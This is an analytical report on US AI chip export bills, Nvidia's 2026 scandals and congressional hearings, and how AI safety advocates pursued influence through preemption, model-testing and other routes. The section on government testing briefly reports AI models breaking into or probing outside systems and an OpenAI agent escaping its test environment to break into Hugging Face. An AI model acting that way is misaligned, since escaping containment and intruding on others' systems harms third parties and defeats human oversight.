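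By mid-July all three bills were in the manager's amendment, a package of additions that the senators in charge of the defense bill assemble before the full Senate considers it. Their inclusion showed that senior members of both parties approved, but the Senate still had to adopt the package, and Democrats were refusing to begin debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, so the chip bills had apparently not had the Senate floor vote that the GAIN AI Act had won a year earlier.

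The three new bills were stronger than the GAIN AI Act in other ways. They had a chairman with a reason to protect them, because Mast had sponsored one himself and taken all three through his committee. The White House, which had campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, gave technical assistance on the wording of the new bills.

### Anthropic leaves its trade association

ITI, the technology trade group that had opposed the GAIN AI Act, wrote to both armed services committees shortly before the Senate returned from its summer recess on September 14. It asked them to remove the three bills, arguing that they would hurt America's position in world markets. According to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, ITI called the 18-month period "an eternity". Axios describes this as a period for reviewing licenses, while Faisal and the report that Banks republished describe it as a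 ban on Blackwell sales.

Anthropic, which supported all three bills, left the trade group ITI. ITI, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, replied that its members were "aligned" in thinking that the bills would undermine the American tech stack. Some of Nvidia's largest customers had supported limits on its sales to China in 2025, and ITI's statement suggests that fewer technology companies supported those limits a year later. However, members of a trade group may disagree with its position without saying so.

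Anthropic lost little by leaving ITI. It competes with Chinese AI developers, sells no chips to China, and had already disagreed with OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation. Its departure made it harder for ITI to claim to speak for the leading AI companies. There is no sign that the departure changed any lawmaker's vote, and support from conservative groups such as Heritage Action and American Compass probably mattered more to Republicans.

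### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain chips covered by the export controls. It also suspects Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after reports that he had had a relationship with her.

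The Commerce Department's conduct matters more for export policy. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) describes a growing belief within the administration that Howard Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed. Scott Bessent hinted at this on television, saying that his department and others had agreed to put the company on a list of firms that threaten national security, but that Commerce "has the pen". According to Axios, Lutnick had also received a highly classified memo warning about the relationship. Lawmakers criticized the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. He was still in office three weeks later.

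Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. It said his return posed no national security risk and that it had relied on input from senior US government officials. Republican Senator John Cornyn asked, "Based on what?" VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return* reports that several lawmakers thought the decision made tighter chip controls more urgent.

Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness in criminal cases about possible smuggling to China, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Prosecutors do not seem to be targeting the company.

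### Three days of questioning

House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, then alleged that Teter had testified to being given direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Agencies often consult the companies they regulate, but sharing drafts with the Chinese customers the rules were meant to restrict would be much harder to defend, because it would give those customers time to buy or rent chips before the rules took effect. Kim is a critic of the sales and was describing the testimony secondhand. He did not specify which drafts Teter shared or whether Commerce knew.

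At the public hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. He and his company had denied this until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Warren accused him of lying about the smuggling. His earlier denials were wrong, but she would need evidence of what he knew at the time to show that he lied.

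Banks asked Huang about the GAIN AI Act, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The sum matches Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for 2025, which also covered other subjects. If Huang has stopped opposing limits on sales to China, the bills have lost their most powerful opponent, but in his written testimony he still put selling American chips widely first among his principles.

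The senators who led the hearing wanted the same controls for different reasons. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said in his opening statement that there would be a winner "in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option. Warren told the hearing that she wanted to rein in AI development and would fight for this in the next Congress (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She treated the chip controls as a separate issue, saying that Americans supported them whatever they thought of AI regulation.

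The committee also voted, without audible opposition, to let Scott subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear on December 17. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, pushed for the vote because Lutnick had already postponed once. Scott and Warren were also open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board. In *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony*, Touchberry (2026) expected senators to call cabinet officials too.

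### What the allegations changed

Before anyone outside government had heard of the memo, the House committee had approved all three bills, the Senate's managers had included them in the defense package, and the White House had helped with the text. The allegations therefore did not create the bills or put them in the package. But that earlier support might not have been enough for the bills to become law, because the GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's package and was not enacted.

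In November, it became more embarrassing for the White House to have chip bills removed again. Chris MacKenzie of ARI said at the time that the White House was the remaining obstacle, and that backing Nvidia against Congress would now be damaging. On November 12 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said he favored limiting China's access to the technology and saw "a developing consensus" in Congress. Johnson had not needed to choose a side while Scalise was uncommitted and the bills were only in the Senate's package. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described many Republicans signaling support for tighter controls.

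Scott is the hardest case to judge. He did not publicly support the measures until December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing, and Politico called this his first public support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The timing suggests that the allegations influenced him, but committee chairs often withhold consent until the last weeks of negotiation, when they have the most leverage. Scott had also supported limits on American investment in Chinese technology the year before, and in his opening statement he described smuggling and remote access as concerns that senators had raised for months. He might have agreed in December anyway, perhaps after winning more concessions.

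The terms of the bills are some evidence that the allegations did not have a large effect. Supporters did not get the two-year Blackwell ban back, and they accepted the weaker rule on servicing machines. The remote access provision may be an exception. Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act from the summer do not mention it, and in mid-November lawmakers were still promoting a separate bill on remote access, so they may have added the provision to the main bill after the news about Megaspeed. The allegations probably made the bills more likely to pass without making them much stricter.

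Safety groups could take advantage of the moment because the bills were already written and had Republican sponsors. The groups had helped with both, but they did not cause the investigation and could not have planned on the bills' chief opponent resigning a month before the final negotiations.

### The position on December 4

Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip bills needed. He gave it exactly a year after Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that negotiators had left out the GAIN AI Act. When he approved the bills, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. According to Faisal, they had not released the final text by December 4, though Bloomberg expected it as soon as that week. Neither chamber had voted on it.

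Trump's position is unclear. The White House declined to comment on the bills in November, and its help with the wording does not show support, since officials often help draft bills they would rather not see passed. The administration's clearest statement came from Bessent, who said around November 20 that older Nvidia chips sold to China needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). That is compatible with a ban on Blackwell, which he already treats as off limits, but harder to reconcile with a 30-day review of H200 sales. The White House therefore has most reason to resist the review.

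Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because he wants the military spending and money for the Iran war. West is probably right that Trump would not veto the bill, but in 2025 the White House did not need a veto because it got the GAIN AI Act removed before the text was published. The chip bills will be much safer once leaders publish a text that includes them.

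Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. He expected a trade in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips, though there is no evidence of an explicit bargain. Steinhauser spoke when Scott's endorsement was only just becoming public, but his estimate is still cautious for someone who wants the bills to pass, since every lawmaker who could have blocked their inclusion had agreed to it.

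## Chip policy compared with other routes to the administration

While campaigning for chip limits, safety advocates also fought attempts to override state AI laws and asked the government to test advanced models. Anthropic dealt with the White House on its own behalf. Some of these efforts achieved more than the advocates expected, but it is often hard to tell whether anyone in the White House had listened to them.

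### Five tests of a bridge

A government sometimes does what a group wants for reasons that have nothing to do with the group, so counting victories is a poor way to compare the routes. Five questions help more:

- Access: do the officials who decide the matter hear from the advocates, or from someone who shares their view?
- Decisions: did the administration do something it had not planned to do, or drop something it had?
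- Cause: does a document, a meeting or a sequence of events link the change to the advocates?
- Durability: did the decision survive the next attempt to reverse it?
- Cost: what did the route cost the advocates' other goals?

These questions concern the White House and the departments. Republicans in Congress are a separate audience, because they can force an administration to do things it dislikes. Conservative groups are useful mainly when lawmakers or officials listen to them. The GAIN AI Act failed despite support from both congressional Republicans and conservative groups.

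### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's main budget bill with a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Overriding state law like this is called preemption. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opponents ranging from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, including 17 Republican governors. Some opponents wanted to protect child safety laws their states had just passed. Others had religious reasons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place on Earth that nothing else should take.

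Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if their provisions really concern the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that senators therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. On June 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of performers' likenesses.

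Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes what happened next. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took it to the Senate leadership the next day, and by late evening she had abandoned the deal. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted for removal once he saw he had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition.

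The evidence of causation is stronger here than for any other route. The analysis addressed the one thing Blackburn wanted, and she changed her mind within a day. But Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis were reportedly calling her office at the same time, and she probably had more to fear from them than from a legal institute.

Trump tried again that autumn, asking Congress to put preemption in the annual defense bill. Negotiators left it out. They also dropped the GAIN AI Act, as the White House wanted. The final bill included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The alliance with the populists thus succeeded against the White House in the same negotiations in which the alliance with the hawks failed. This comparison somewhat overstates the strength of the populist alliance,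 since keeping a measure out of the defense bill is easier than getting one in.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to in December 2025. In June 2026 the White House tried to win over part of the opposition by offering to support online child safety legislation, protections against digital replicas and age checks if Congress would block state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Blackburn had accepted a similar trade a year earlier. People whose main concern is children can accept such a deal without losing much, which leaves safety advocates with fewer allies in opposing it.

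The Great American AI Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, divided safety advocates. It would have required outside audits of advanced AI developers and given the federal AI standards center $100 million a year. In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but ARI opposed it. Steinhauser also opposed it, arguing in a statement carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing unless Congress narrowed the preemption. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought the trade worthwhile because the government badly needs the capacity the bill would have built, and waiting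 for a better bill would lose time.

Some conservative partners were easier to satisfy. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* describes the Alliance for a Better Future, which includes the Heritage Foundation and planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026. The group was formed partly in response to tech companies' attempts to eliminate state protections. Yet in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, it praised a later version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, the FRONTIER Act, as a serious step forward. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats called that version a nonstarter because it still preempted state laws.

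By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Trahan had revised her own bill. The election partly explains this, since Democrats are about to take control of Congress. Still, the July 2025 result has lasted 17 months despite repeated pressure from the White House. The alliance did well on cause and durability but poorly on access, because it blocked the administration without persuading it.

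### Government testing of advanced models

Trump's first moves on AI testing were setbacks for safety advocates. On his first day in office, he revoked Biden's order on AI safety evaluations. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept much of its work, but the announcement listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks to test for and left out loss of control.

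Policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 5 the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The same day, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it examine models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

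Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended that the government use the Defense Production Act to require labs to report on risks from hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Bannon and 60 others, including about three dozen church leaders, sent Trump a letter asking him to order mandatory testing and government approval of the most advanced models, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, sponsored the letter.

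Trump withdrew an order on AI testing at the last minute in late May, then signed it on June 2. It asks companies to submit models for testing but does not compel them. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Dave Kasten, an AI policy commentator, found the 30-day review period reasonable but said a review before public release would miss earlier use inside companies. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

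Transformer credits Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. David Sacks had led the effort to stop it. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and thought the order was a mistake, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent within the Admin". He had no reason to flatter that contingent, so his remark is good evidence that it existed, but not that outside groups had built it.

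Officials soon went beyond the order. By July, technology executives were complaining about ad hoc government moves to slow releases, and Bessent had helped design an independent regulator modeled on Finra, which supervises stockbrokers (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). The administration finished its testing framework in early August but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that he had not.

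Trump's own position was inconsistent. Early in September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On September 29 he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that between those dates, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American government websites.

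In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the force used its first meeting to commission a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". CAISI's list sixteen months earlier had not included model control. The force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, now says the administration's approach in effect requires approval before a release.

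These changes in White House policy are larger than any that safety advocates can point to on chips, but the advocates' part in them is much less clear. Bullock dates the shift to Mythos, and later incidents kept up the pressure. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face, as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts. The advocates usually did not get the specific measures they asked for. Humans First wanted mandatory approval and ARI wanted compulsory reports, but the June order was voluntary, and the framework stayed secret. The administration has since moved closer to what they wanted, but it could drop its testing system as quickly as it adopted it, because no statute requires the system.

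### The safety items in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared an AI race. It also recommended research into how AI models work and how to control them, government tests of advanced models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders to stop terrorists from buying the ingredients of a pathogen. Its section on export controls suggested using location checks to keep chips out of hostile countries. The administration had therefore put safety policy and chip policy in the same document nine months before Mythos.

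The plan had some practical effect. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their testing agreements with CAISI to fit the plan's priorities. The plan could do less about DNA screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still urging Congress to make screening compulsory.

Safety groups and Anthropic had asked for several of these things, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence. Ball supported government testing but did not share the movement's enthusiasm for the June order or the military case for chip controls. Advocates got more use from quoting the plan, as Oren Cass and ARI did when they defended chip limits to Republicans. Under the plan, however, agencies were also supposed to be wary of funding AI projects in states with burdensome AI rules, which made it awkward to quote for anyone trying to protect those rules.

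### Anthropic and the White House

Anthropic could reach officials whom nonprofits could not, but its relations with them fluctuated. By June 2025 the White House was reportedly annoyed that the company had lobbied against the ban on state AI laws and against the chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favorable regulation. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* quotes the company's reply that it had "alignment with the Trump administration on key areas of AI policy".

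Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favor AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. In March 2026, after a dispute about limits on military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon named the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, as Transformer reported at the time. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that it said kept its own bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it still objected to the punishment of Anthropic (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*).

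Two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the designation. By June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking, possibly with Anthropic staff working inside the agency. Anthropic had built something the government wanted, and does not seem to have won anyone over by argument in those weeks.

That fits a theory Anthropic has held for years, which Hashim (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The theory is that a leading AI company gets access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to argue for strong rules. Hashim thinks Anthropic failed to do so when it could. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers, and Hashim considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In his view, it might even make it legally harder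 to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic did have access, but its bill hurts the rest of the movement if lawmakers take it as the most that safety advocates want.

### How the movement judged its own record

On the Monday when Blackburn's deal with Cruz seemed to have settled the fight over state AI laws, Hashim wrote on social media that the AI safety world might need to think harder about how it "keeps losing every single major policy fight." The ban on those laws failed less than 24 hours later. He corrected himself in his newsletter that Friday and gave a good deal of credit to ARI, LawAI and the youth-led group Encode.

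Hashim then partly defended his earlier claim. Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban that spared laws on children and performers, and many of the groups opposing it cared about those subjects, not catastrophe. He concluded that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed, and that the vote was better seen as a victory for opponents of the tech industry. He thought safety groups could win when more powerful people wanted the same thing, but that success otherwise looked distant. He was writing about populists, but safety groups depend on the hawks in the same way when it comes to chips.

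Others drew more optimistic lessons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf he could not remember the tech industry suffering such a defeat. ARI's Chris MacKenzie expected the same bipartisan energy to produce actual safeguards. But in June 2026 Hashim wrote that federal action on frontier safety had yielded no wins. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

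The populist alliance also has critics within the field. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said in October that he was disappointed at how comfortable parts of the AI policy world had become with populism, and at their willingness to sacrifice important principles to advance their aims. Richard Ngo's complaint about helping people who want to win a race is similar, since both men worry about what advocates end up endorsing to keep their partners.

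Hashim was more hopeful by December. He called the new bills in Congress an "immensely positive sign", although only one of them, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer.

### The routes side by side

| Route | Access to officials | White House decisions changed | Evidence that advocates caused it | Durability | Cost to other goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip limits | Mostly through hawks | Blackwell refused, remote access restricted; H200 approved | Weak | Blackwell refusal since October 2025; bills not yet passed | Race language |
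| State AI laws | Little | None; Congress blocked preemption | Good for July 2025 | 17 months so far | Partners who may settle for less |
| Model testing | Sympathetic senior officials | June order, September accord, audit deadline | Weak; Mythos explains more | Six months, with no statute behind it | A secret framework |
| AI Action Plan | Unclear | Safety research and testing included | Weak | Partly carried out | Pressure on state laws |
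| Anthropic's own dealings | Best, but unstable | Agencies allowed back to its models | Good, though its technology did the work | Reversed twice in 2026 | A weak draft bill |

The best argument that chip policy was safety advocates' strongest route to the administration is its timing, which the table does not show. Trump refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in October 2025, six months before Mythos, when his administration was still dismantling most of Biden's safety policy. Limiting China's access to chips was one of the few restrictions on AI companies that senior officials would defend in that period. Chip policy may also be the first of these routes to produce a binding federal law, since testing rests on an executive order and companies' promises.

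However, the officials who kept Blackwell chips from China might well have done so even if no safety group had taken up the subject. The testing decisions of 2026 also address dangers from AI itself, including loss of control, and they apply to American companies, which build the most capable models. A movement that exists because of those dangers should value an official who takes them seriously more than one who agrees with it only about exports. The chip argument is stronger on laws and Republicans in Congress, while the testing argument is stronger on what the White House came to believe.

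### Whether work on chips helped or hurt the other routes

There is little sign that Republicans who supported the chip bills became more open to safety bills, as would be expected if chip policy had helped safety advocates get heard on other subjects. When Republican senators blocked the two safety bills in September, three chip bills with Republican support were already in the Senate's defense package.

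The conservative groups overlap more. Heritage Action signed the letter for the chip bills, and the Heritage Foundation joined the Alliance for a Better Future. Bannon fought the ban on state AI laws, gave Jim Banks a platform for the GAIN AI Act and signed the letter on testing. But the fight over state laws came first, so any trust that carried over probably went from state laws to chips.

Inside the administration, Bessent supported both the testing order in June and new chip controls in November, while Sacks opposed the order and wanted to sell China more chips. Mythos probably changed how officials thought about AI in general, which is a simpler explanation for Bessent's support for testing than his views on chips. David Feith also cited Mythos in his Senate testimony to argue for chip limits, so the model strengthened the case for both policies.

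There is also little evidence that work on chip exports hurt advocates' standing with the administration. The only documented case is the White House's annoyance with Anthropic in June 2025, which was also caused by the company's opposition to the ban on state laws. The damage did not last, since Trump signed the safety accord with Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026, the same month the company left its trade association over the chip bills. Nvidia's attacks on "doomers" did not stop the testing order either.

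Chip limits could also have helped indirectly, by making it easier for companies to be cautious. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow its development of more capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and held back a finished one. The safety argument for chip controls had always assumed that companies would use a lead this way, but they seldom had. The companies gave safety as their reason, and Lau and colleagues' account does not mention the shortage of chips in China, so any claim that the controls made the decision easier is a guess.
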